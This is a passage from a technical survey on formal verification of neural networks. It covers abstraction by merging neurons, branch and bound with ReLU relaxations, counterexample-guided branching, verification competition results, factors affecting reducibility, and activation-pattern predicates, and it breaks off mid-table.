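Xiang and Shao applied the method to one safety property of 27 ACAS Xu networks, using small networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Each check on a small network took less than 1.3 seconds, and 18 proofs carried over to the original networks. Of the other nine original networks, three violated the property. The remaining six satisfied it, but ε was too large to prove this.

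The time saved is less than one would expect from these numbers, because the nine undecided networks include the five slowest to verify. Checking all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds, of which the nine undecided ones took 1,792. Trying the small networks first and falling back on the originals therefore saves about a fifth of the time. The reported times also do not appear to include computing ε. That step could be slow, since the combined network contains the whole original, though one value of ε can be reused for many properties on the same inputs.

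Equivalence checking uses a verifier to determine whether two networks' outputs ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance, where a tolerance of 0 means exact equivalence. This is an ordinary verification query on the combined network. The task is easier if both networks have the same structure, because a tool can then track the differences between matching neurons. *SimCert* (2026) notes that this suits quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits but usually keeps the structure, whereas developers mostly evaluate pruned networks only by experiment. *SimCert* proposes a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original. This certificate is weaker than a sound proof because it leaves some chance of error.

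Pruning can also make the verification problem itself smaller. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encodes robustness queries for solvers that minimise an energy function of binary variables, and a pruned network needs fewer of these variables. A result for the pruned network can be transferred to the original by bounding the difference between their outputs. If no output differs by more than τ anywhere in the region, the margin (the correct label's score minus the highest other score) differs by at most 2τ, because one score can fall by τ while the other rises by τ.

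The original network is robust if the pruned network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the region, and not robust if that margin is −2τ or lower at some input. Both tests require knowing τ, which the theorem takes as given. Computing τ for every input in the region still requires analyzing the original network.

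## Splitting on activation signs as a form of refinement

The reductions described so far make a network smaller before verification. The leading verifiers mostly keep the network at full size and simplify its activation functions instead. They replace each ReLU whose behaviour is uncertain with a few linear constraints. If the constraints are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and tries again in each. Researchers call this method branch and bound.

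### Linear constraints for an unstable ReLU

The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum that enters each ReLU. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable and the verifier has to approximate it. All other neurons are stable, and the verifier can represent them exactly because they are linear between their bounds.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the standard one. If c is the sum entering the neuron and d is its output, the constraints are

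d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of d against c, these constraints enclose a triangle. The ReLU runs along its two lower edges, and the upper edge is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Such a set of constraints is called a *relaxation*. It is an over-approximation because the triangle contains every value the neuron can take.

Linear constraints preserve relationships between neurons that merging loses. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0.9 and 1.1, both neurons are always active, so a verifier that tracks linear relationships finds the exact range [−0.1, 0.1]. The best merging method gave [−0.3, 0.3].

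### A proof with one split

Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1,

and suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.25. It is true, because y = −x when x is positive and y = 0 otherwise, so y never exceeds 0.

Both neurons are unstable. Bounding each one separately gives y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1. The triangles do better. They give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, and they require ReLU(2x) to be at least 0 and at least 2x, so

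y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. This bound is still too loose to prove the property, because the relaxation allows the first neuron to be 0.5 at x = 0, where its true value is 0.

The verifier now splits on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = x − 2x = −x, which is at most 0.
- If x < 0, both neurons are inactive and y = 0.

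Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is finished. One split fixed the signs of two neurons' inputs because x and 2x always have the same sign. In a larger network, a split makes one neuron linear and may fix the signs of some others' inputs by tightening their bounds.

Solving a linear program for each case is the most exact way to use the triangles, but it is slow for thousands of cases. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Zhong and colleagues sped up by removing stable neurons, instead computes simpler bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line d ≥ αc, where α can be any number from 0 to 1, and adjusts α to get the best bound. In the example, this gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2αx. The bound is 1 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1, but for α = ¼ the terms with x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the same as with the full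 triangle. The β in the name refers to a technique for including the constraints from earlier splits in this calculation.

### Comparison with the CEGAR loop

Branch and bound has counterparts to all the main parts of abstraction refinement for programs.

| Program verification | Branch and bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | Network with relaxed ReLUs | Both neurons replaced by triangles |
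| Spurious counterexample | Input that violates the property only on the relaxed network | x = 0, with y = 0.5 instead of 0 |
| Predicate | "This neuron is active" | x ≥ 0 |
| Refinement | Splitting a case in two | x ≥ 0 and x < 0 |

The predicates come from the network itself, so nobody has to invent them or know what a neuron represents. There is only one per ReLU, and the relaxation is exact once every neuron has a fixed state, so refinement must terminate, which is not guaranteed for programs. The drawback is that the set of predicates is fixed, so if the short explanation for a property compares two neurons, the verifier may need many cases to express it using signs alone.

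This is still abstraction even though the network doesn't shrink, because an abstraction has to be easier to reason about than the original, and linear constraints are easier to reason about. Predicate abstraction doesn't shorten the program either, and Vinzent and colleagues' policy predicate abstraction kept the whole neural network in every query.

Each split can also double the number of cases. Predicate abstraction has the same problem, which program analysis tools limit by tracking each predicate only where it matters. Branch and bound similarly splits only the cases it has not yet proved.

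The more serious difference is how the tools choose a refinement. The CEGAR loop finds where the abstract counterexample departs from the real system and splits there. Most branching rules don't use the counterexample. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would tighten the bound. FSB, a slower rule, tries promising splits and keeps the best one. Either might choose a neuron whose relaxation is already exact at the spurious counterexample, so the counterexample survives in one of the two new cases. Splitting on activation signs is therefore abstraction refinement, but it usually isn't guided by counterexamples.

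Some tools learn from the cases they finish. Planet, Ehlers's verifier, uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver to choose neuron states and linear programming to check them. When a combination of states cannot contain a violation, Planet looks for the states responsible. It lets each fixed neuron break its constraint by some amount and minimises a weighted total of these amounts. Neurons whose amount is zero had no part in the contradiction. Planet repeats the calculation to isolate a small conflicting set, then excludes that combination from the rest of the search. SLAM similarly extracts a few contradictory constraints from an impossible program path.

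### The first abstraction refinement for networks

The difference between refining after a counterexample and being guided by one appears in the earliest work on the subject. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) verified networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. Their tool divides a neuron's input range into steps of width p and encloses the sigmoid on each step in a box of height p/4, which is tall enough because the sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼.

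If the solver finds a spurious counterexample, the tool divides p by a fixed factor and starts again. This shrinks every box on every neuron, including those unrelated to the counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their method "counterexample triggered" rather than counterexample-guided.

They tested it on a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's position from the angles of its six joints. All the training positions were between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the question was whether the network's output could leave a given range.

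| Allowed range in metres | Result | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 | violated | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.55 | violated | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | proved | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.6 | proved | 1 | 0.79 |

Refinement was needed most when the allowed range was close to the network's true range, since a coarse abstraction was enough to prove a wider range. The tool also added spurious counterexamples to the training data, on the theory that the network might be weak where the abstraction was weak. Networks retrained on this data were safer.

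The method did not scale. Ehlers puts these networks at 6 nodes, presumably not counting the inputs, and notes that this is far too few for most applications.

### Refining the region where a violation could be

A verifier can also tighten a relaxation without splitting. In the example, suppose that some input violates y ≤ 0.25. Under the relaxation, y can exceed 0.25 only if x lies between −0.5 and 1/6, so the violation must be in that range. On this smaller range, the upper edge of the triangle for ReLU(x) falls from (x + 1)/2 to x/4 + 1/8. The new upper bound on y is 0.125, again reached at x = 0. This contradicts the assumption, so no violation exists.

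Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, built a tool called DeepSRGR on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Run DeepPoly, the bound-propagation method that Ashok and colleagues also used. If its bounds prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the assumption that the property fails to DeepPoly's linear constraints. The result is a region that contains every possible violation.
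3. Use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each input and each unstable neuron in this region. If the constraints contradict each other, the region is empty and there is no violation.
4. Run DeepPoly again with the tighter bounds, and repeat up to a fixed number of times.

For a robustness property, the tool does this separately for each label that might overtake the correct one.

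Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The property to prove is that y₂ − y₁ is always positive. DeepPoly's first lower bound on this difference is −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. A violation would require x₁ to be between −1 and 0 and x₂ to be between −1 and −2/3. Within these bounds, the first neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1/3 and 1 instead of −2 and 2, and DeepPoly's lower bound rises to 0.25, which proves the property.

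In 2017, Ehlers had already described the idea of including the property when computing bounds, with the same option of repeating the calculation. Yang and colleagues combined this idea with DeepPoly, which is much more precise than the simple interval bounds Ehlers started from.

DeepSRGR refines the abstraction using the whole region of possible violations rather than a single counterexample, because Yang and colleagues say a counterexample would be hard to construct in their setting. The method is sound but incomplete, since it stops after a fixed number of rounds. On MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, it proved robustness for larger radii than DeepPoly and determined the state of a large share of the unstable neurons. Yang and colleagues also used it to bound the probability of a wrong label within a region, and some of these bounds were up to two orders of magnitude better than DeepPoly's.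 They compared it only with DeepPoly, so the results show that refinement recovers a lot of lost precision, but not whether it does so faster than splitting.

### Choosing a split at the counterexample

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) set out to make branch and bound a true CEGAR loop. They added a new branching rule, DRG-BaB, to α,β-CROWN. The rule identifies the neurons whose relaxation is loosest at the spurious counterexample.

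Their motivating example has two unstable neurons with the same effect on the output. The sum entering neuron A lies between −2 and 18, and the sum entering neuron B lies between −4 and 4. Suppose the sums at the spurious counterexample are 8 for A and 0 for B. The upper edge of A's triangle is 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9 there, which is 1 above the true value. B's upper edge is 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2, which is 2 above the true value. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error as splitting A, although a rule that prefers wide ranges would split A.

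DRG-BaB multiplies this gap by the neuron's influence on the current bound and splits the neuron with the highest product. It counts only gaps at the upper edge of the triangle, so neurons that affect the bound through the lower line score 0. α,β-CROWN can already adjust the slope of the lower line, but the upper edge depends only on l and u, so splitting is the main way to improve it.

Finding the relaxation's exact worst point would require linear programming, so DRG-BaB uses the worst point of α,β-CROWN's final bound as the counterexample instead. That bound is a linear function of the inputs, so its worst point on a box is always at a corner. Finding this corner takes almost no computation, but the corner can differ from the relaxation's true worst point. In the one-input example, the corners are x = −1 and x = 1, where the triangle for ReLU(x) has no gap. Both neurons would score 0,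 even though the first neuron is clearly the problem at the true worst point, x = 0. Such zero scores are less likely with many inputs, because a corner then rarely puts a neuron at the end of its range.

The table gives the average number of branches per query, with the average time in seconds in brackets. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
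| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

On average, DRG-BaB did far better than BaBSR on the deep network, somewhat better on the base network and worse on the other two. A few hard queries dominate these averages. The median on the deep network was 1 branch with BaBSR and 0 with DRG-BaB. On the wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, although its average time was higher. FSB, which tries out splits and ignores the counterexample, needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was the fastest on average on three.

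To test which parts of the rule matter, Li and colleagues also measured the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the counterexample. On the deep network, this raised the average only from 8 to 11 branches, so using the counterexample explains very little of the improvement over BaBSR's 1,699. Using the counterexample helped more on the wide network, where using the centre took 79,847 branches, but DRG-BaB did worse than BaBSR on average there.

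Ignoring the lower edges had a much larger effect. On deep-network queries that both versions solved, the verifier needed an average of 976 branches when it counted gaps at both edges and 9 when it counted only those at the upper edges. So most of the gain seems to come from concentrating on errors the verifier cannot reduce in any other way. In experiments with merged networks, learning from failed proofs also contributed less than a good starting abstraction.

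### Results of the verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. They then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

The table shows the main track of VNN-COMP for the last two years, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Its data come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Zonotopes and star sets describe a set of activation vectors while preserving linear relationships between neurons.

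| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds with branch and bound |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets with branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes with splits on inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | Splits on neurons, with learning from conflicts as in Planet |
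| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | Star sets, from coarse to exact |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | Zonotopes with splits on inputs and neurons |

In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, and Vibecheck solved 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

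SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an adversarial attack and then computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. An attack is therefore usually enough to refute a false property, but most proofs in the competition needed more than basic bounds. Not all of the difference is due to splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other ways to tighten its bounds.

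No team mentions merging neurons in its tool description in either year, not even the CORA team, although Ladner and Althoff implemented their merging method in CORA. Marabou, which researchers used in most of the experiments on merged networks, did not compete in either year. The competitions therefore don't test merging directly, but they show that a verifier can rank at the top without it.

One likely reason is that the number of neurons matters less to these tools than the number of unstable ones. Relusplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. Merging can make a network smaller but still leave the verifier with many unstable neurons and looser bounds.

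The competition also shows that a high score does not guarantee that a tool's answers are correct. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They want to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property is true.

Branch and bound still times out on some practical queries. For another 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. All six networks had undergone certified training, which is meant to make robustness easier to prove, but 2,994 queries still timed out. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. For networks trained and tested at a radius of 8/255, the rate was about 1.3% for both widths.

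## Why some networks can be abstracted and others cannot

Published reduction rates for neural networks range from zero to about 95%. Part of the spread arises because researchers call neurons redundant in three different senses:

- *Accuracy redundancy*: a tool can remove the neurons and the network still labels about as many test inputs correctly.
- *Regional redundancy*: a tool can remove the neurons and still prove a property of the original network on one set of inputs, such as the neighbourhood of an image.
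- *Global redundancy*: the network computes the same output without the neurons on every permitted input.

In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, neither neuron has global redundancy, but each has regional redundancy. ReLU(−x) is always 0 for x between 0.4 and 0.6, and ReLU(x) is always 0 for x between −0.6 and −0.4. If every test input were positive, ReLU(−x) would also have accuracy redundancy, even though removing it would change the output for every negative x.

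Global redundancy implies both regional and accuracy redundancy, but neither of those implies the other. A network can shrink a lot for every query even if each of its neurons is needed for some input.

### Width and depth

Ashok and colleagues measured accuracy redundancy in MNIST networks of different shapes. They used DeepAbstract, which clusters neurons by their values on sample images, to merge as many neurons as possible while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. The last column is calculated from the other two.

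| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Neurons removed | Average left per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 15.5% | 85 |
| 4 × 100 | 15.5% | 85 |
| 5 × 100 | 21.2% | 79 |
| 6 × 100 | 13.3% | 87 |
| 6 × 50 | 5.7% | 47 |
| 6 × 200 | 30.2% | 140 |
| 6 × 300 | 39.9% | 180 |
| 6 × 1,000 | 61.7% | 383 |

Width made a large difference and depth made little. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons and that the rest are spare. But if that minimum were fixed, the values in the last column would level off as the layers got wider. Instead, they keep rising.

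Clustering probably misses some of the redundancy in wide layers. LiNNA, the tool that replaces a neuron with a linear combination of others, removed 80% of the neurons from MNIST networks with at least 400 per layer without a significant loss of accuracy. Chau and colleagues removed only 55% of the neurons from such networks by merging those with nearly equal incoming weights. Adding layers slightly improved LiNNA's results but slightly worsened those of Chau and colleagues.

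A layer's position in the network also matters. In another test, Ashok and colleagues shrank six-layer networks until their accuracy was about 95%. The last three layers ended up with around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. One possible reason is that the early layers do most of the processing needed to recognise a digit, and the later ones only pass on a little information.

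A wide network can still have few neurons that can be removed without much loss of accuracy if its task is hard. LiNNA could remove about 60% of the neurons from networks with three layers of 100 neurons before accuracy dropped much, both on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Chau and colleagues saw no such plateau in accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 neurons per layer. They suspect this is due to the network's size and accuracy, since this kind of network is hard to train well on CIFAR-10.

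### The gap between accuracy and proof

On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepAbstract removed 39.9% of the neurons when it only had to preserve accuracy, but 14.7% at its best setting for transferring robustness proofs. This result is the basis for Ladner and Althoff's remark that 80–90% of the neurons remain once formal error bounds are required. However, the theorem behind the robustness proofs has gaps.

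A method that must preserve proofs can sometimes remove more neurons than one that must preserve only accuracy. On a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, Ladner and Althoff's sound method removed 45% of the neurons at an input radius of 0.005 and still verified every image. DeepAbstract removed 30.2% from a network of the same shape when it only had to preserve accuracy. The sound method can remove more because it builds a new network for each image. A neuron that is essential for recognising sevens may be inactive for every input near a particular image of a 1, so the method can remove it for that image.

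### The size of the input region

Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer that receives the sum s on some image. If every pixel can change by up to r, the sum can change by up to

r · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where w₁, …, wₙ are the neuron's incoming weights. The neuron is certain to be stable if s is further from 0 than this.

Suppose a neuron has 784 weights, each 0.05 or −0.05, so their absolute values add up to 39.2. If each pixel can change by up to 0.001, the neuron's input sum s can change by about 0.04. If each pixel can change by up to 0.005, s can change by about 0.2. If s is −0.1 for the original image, the neuron is inactive throughout the smaller region, and a tool can delete it without error. In the larger region, it can become active. The inputs to later layers are the outputs of earlier neurons, which vary over their own ranges, so the uncertainty can build up.

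The table shows how this affected Ladner and Althoff's method on two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons. The tolerance was 0.005 throughout, and the tool verified as many images on the reduced networks as on the originals.

| Input radius | Neurons kept, sigmoid | Neurons kept, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 42% | 56% |
| 0.002 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 29% |

The sigmoid network depended less on the radius because many of its neurons were saturated, meaning their output was close to 0 or 1 and hardly changed. If the sum entering a sigmoid neuron lies between 5 and 7, the output lies between 0.993 and 0.999. A ReLU neuron would pass on the whole range, because ReLU is flat only for negative inputs.

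Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, and a convolutional network's shared weights produce similar values for similarly coloured patches, which makes its neurons easier to merge. In one example, Ladner and Althoff let each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck change by up to 0.01, and all 3,072 values fitted into 21 merge buckets. Their tool merged barely any neurons in a convolutional sigmoid network when it used only buckets at 0 and 1, so the buckets have to match the colours in the image.

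The small patches probably help as well. A neuron with few incoming weights tends to have a small sum in the formula above, so its range is narrow.

### How tight the property is

An abstraction can prove a property only if its error is no larger than the slack, which is the distance between the threshold and the worst value the original network reaches. In the earlier example with three neurons and a true maximum of 7, merging alone could prove y ≤ 12 with one neuron and y ≤ 8 with two, but proving y ≤ 7 would have taken all three.

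For a robustness query, the slack is the smallest lead the correct label has over any other label in the region. An image close to a decision boundary therefore needs a more precise network than one far from it, even at the same radius. This is probably why Ladner and Althoff's tool had to keep 30% of the neurons for one difficult image of a 6. Enlarging the region makes abstraction harder because it widens the neurons' ranges and reduces the slack.

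### Regularisation

Training may explain why reduction rates differ between networks of similar shape. Ladner and Althoff's tool kept 55% of a ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer, but only 5% to 15% of three others with 256 per layer, even though the input radius for those three was twice as large.

The best-studied influence is ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the sum of absolute weights that limits how much a neuron's weighted input can vary. Serra and colleagues report that this regularisation made the weights of each neuron orders of magnitude smaller than its bias. The bias then determines whether the neuron is active, whatever the input.

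In 2020 experiments on MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons, the share of neurons that were stable on all inputs rose from 0 without regularisation to 29% at the weaker setting and 78% at the stronger one. The tool removed only the stable neurons that were always inactive. At the stronger setting, it removed about 62 of the 200 neurons and left about 93 that were always active. A verifier never has to split on those 93, so the number of neurons removed understates how much easier the network became to verify.

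Serra and colleagues later tested 21 combinations of dataset and network shape. In 17 of them, some amount of regularisation improved accuracy, and in 14 of those 17 the more accurate network also had neurons they could remove exactly. Depth again made little difference. At one strength of regularisation, the tool removed about 15% of the neurons both from MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons and from those with five, although it timed out on three of the five deeper networks.

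### Robust training and training for stability

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on inputs that an attack has altered. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, point out that this method resembles ℓ₁ regularisation. In a network without activation functions, an attacker who can change each input by r can change an output by r times the sum of the absolute weights, so the network can resist the attack only if that sum is small.

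This was not enough in practice. Xiao and colleagues used an exact verifier to check an MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, adding one training technique at a time.

| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 |
| + ℓ₁ regularisation | 99.00% | 82% | 22 |
| + setting tiny weights to 0 | 98.99% | 89% | 12 |
| + removing rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 92% | 6 |

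The verifier's time limit was one hour per image for the first network and two minutes for the others. Part of the speedup comes not from stability but from fewer nonzero weights, which make the solver's equations simpler. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers related evidence from small networks by counting linear regions, the sets of inputs on which every neuron keeps the same state. Combining adversarial training with ℓ₁ regularisation reduced the number of regions the most.

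Xiao and colleagues also trained networks for stability directly. For each neuron, they computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the incoming sum and added the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If the neuron is unstable, l and u have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The penalty is almost 1 when l = −2 and u = 2, and almost −1 when l = 1 and u = 3. Training therefore pushes the bounds to the same side of 0.

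On MNIST, a strong version of this penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker versions made verification 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20%, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 40% and accuracy under a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%. The network trained with the penalty was therefore probably less robust, even though more of its images could be proved robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

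Researchers are still developing such penalties. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) combines a term that narrows the neurons' bounds with one that penalises their average distance from stability.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that training for stability produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing one. It instead proposes looking for neurons that become stable on part of the input region while the verifier is splitting that region.

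It is less clear whether training can make neurons more alike, as merging requires. The main experiments with DeepAbstract and LiNNA varied network size but not the training method. Stability only partly helps merging, because two neurons can both be active on every input and still compute very different sums.

### Whether ACAS Xu is a fair test

Ashok and colleagues left out the ACAS Xu networks partly because they consider them too compact. If abstraction works by removing spare neurons, poor results on ACAS Xu might be weak evidence of how well it works on larger networks.

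The evidence that ACAS Xu is unusually compact is weaker than it seems. Gokulanathan and colleagues proved that 4% of its neurons are inactive on all inputs, to within a small threshold. That is low, but Serra and colleagues found no inactive neurons in their unregularised MNIST networks. Xiang and Shao proved a safety property for 18 of 27 ACAS Xu networks using substitute networks with only 20 hidden neurons, so a much smaller network can be close enough to the original for verifying some properties. Compactness should reduce accuracy redundancy more than other kinds, but accuracy redundancy is hard to measure on ACAS Xu without the training data.

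Large input regions could also explain the poor results. Many ACAS Xu properties cover a wide range of situations, such as every state in which the intruder is distant and much slower. Few neurons stay stable over such a region. Ladner and Althoff's tool kept 61% of the neurons for the one ACAS Xu property they report, far more than for most of their image queries.

MNIST networks, by contrast, can be much larger than the task requires. Serra and colleagues reached 97.2% accuracy with 50 hidden neurons, while the largest network in Ashok and colleagues' experiments had 6,000. A high reduction rate on such a network partly reflects how oversized it was. ACAS Xu is a reasonable test for small controllers, which developers have good reason to verify, but neither benchmark is a good guide to large networks on hard tasks.

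### Larger networks and transformers

Larger networks may have a higher share of redundant neurons and still be harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained a small and a large convolutional network for stability on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, the large network was slightly more accurate under attack (93.3% compared with 92.1%), but the verifier proved only 60% of the images robust on it, compared with 81% on the small one. The comparison is not exact, because they had to save memory by using looser bounds when training the large network. They point out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

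The largest networks in the reduction experiments are image classifiers. Ladner and Althoff reduced a CIFAR-10 network with up to 32,768 neurons per layer, and Zhong and colleagues reduced one with 286,820 neurons in total by removing only stable neurons. More recent work has done little to increase these sizes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses merge buckets, but illustrates them on a network with a handful of neurons.

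Apparently no one has published measurements of how far sound merging can shrink a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Ladner and Althoff's method would first need to be extended to handle attention, in which transformers multiply computed values by one another. The trend with width on MNIST can't safely be used to predict the result either, because LiNNA's results were worse on a CIFAR-10 network that was 25 times as wide.

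## Activation patterns and named concepts as predicates

A verifier can leave a network unchanged instead of shrinking it, and reason with predicates on its activation vectors, such as the equation a + b = 1 that completed a proof in an earlier example. Researchers have tried two main kinds. An *activation pattern* specifies which of some chosen neurons are active and which are inactive. A *concept predicate* uses a human word such as "wheels", and a second model determines when it applies.

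### Mining and proving activation patterns

Branch and bound also fixes neurons as active or inactive, but only to answer one query. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) looks for activation patterns worth keeping because every input that follows a given pattern gets the same kind of output.

One of their examples is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and

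- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c.

The network predicts class 1 if y₁ > y₂. The pattern "a active, b inactive" guarantees class 1, because b = 0 makes c = 0.5a and d = 0, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. Both parts of the pattern are necessary. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, both a and b are active and the network predicts class 2. If both are inactive, the scores tie at 0.

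To find such patterns in a larger network, the tool works as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record which neurons of a chosen layer are active and whether the output has the desired property.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the property from the neurons' states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern.
3. Discard candidates that fail on any recorded input, and rank the rest by how many inputs follow them.
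4. Use a verifier, in this case Reluplex, to prove that the pattern implies the property for all inputs.

On one ACAS Xu network, about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs matched a single pattern in the fifth hidden layer that predicted "clear of conflict". The proof succeeded within five minutes, but only after the researchers made the pattern stricter. They don't report how many inputs matched the stricter version of the original pattern.

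They also proved 3,600 patterns that fix neurons in every layer up to the fifth. These came from 5,532 inputs, or fewer than two per pattern. A pattern on a single deep layer covers more inputs because they can reach it in many different ways.

These predicates are exact, and a verifier can check them, but a list of active neurons means nothing to a person. For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues could partly translate the predicates into human terms because the network's inputs have names. From one pattern they derived that, for an intruder at a certain distance, angle and heading, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the two aircraft's speeds. Domain experts confirmed that this was correct and new to them. The same translation for an image classifier gives ranges of pixel values, which are much harder to interpret.

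*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of inference. The tool's rules can also use neurons' values, and its applications include repairing networks and monitoring them while they run.

### Patterns as intermediate steps in a proof

A pattern can serve as an interpolant. A tool can prove that inputs in a set A always give outputs in a set B by showing that every input in A follows some pattern and that the pattern implies an output in B. The first step needs only the layers up to the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu properties.

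| Property | Reluplex alone | With patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour for inputs covered by patterns; up to 2 hours 10 minutes for the rest |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for inputs covered by patterns; up to 1 hour 30 minutes for the rest |

For properties 2 and 3, no single pattern covered all the relevant inputs, so the researchers split the problem into many parts and checked them in parallel. Some of the gain therefore comes from using more processors. Property 1 is a cleaner comparison, but its pattern had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which makes it a long predicate compared with `new = old`.

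### Patterns as specifications

A robustness proof covers a small neighbourhood of one image, and new images usually fall outside it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that any two MNIST images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They propose using activation patterns as specifications instead.

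The pattern for a digit includes every neuron that is in the same state on at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images. The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the pattern for the digit 1 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The test set contains 1,135 images of a 1.

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
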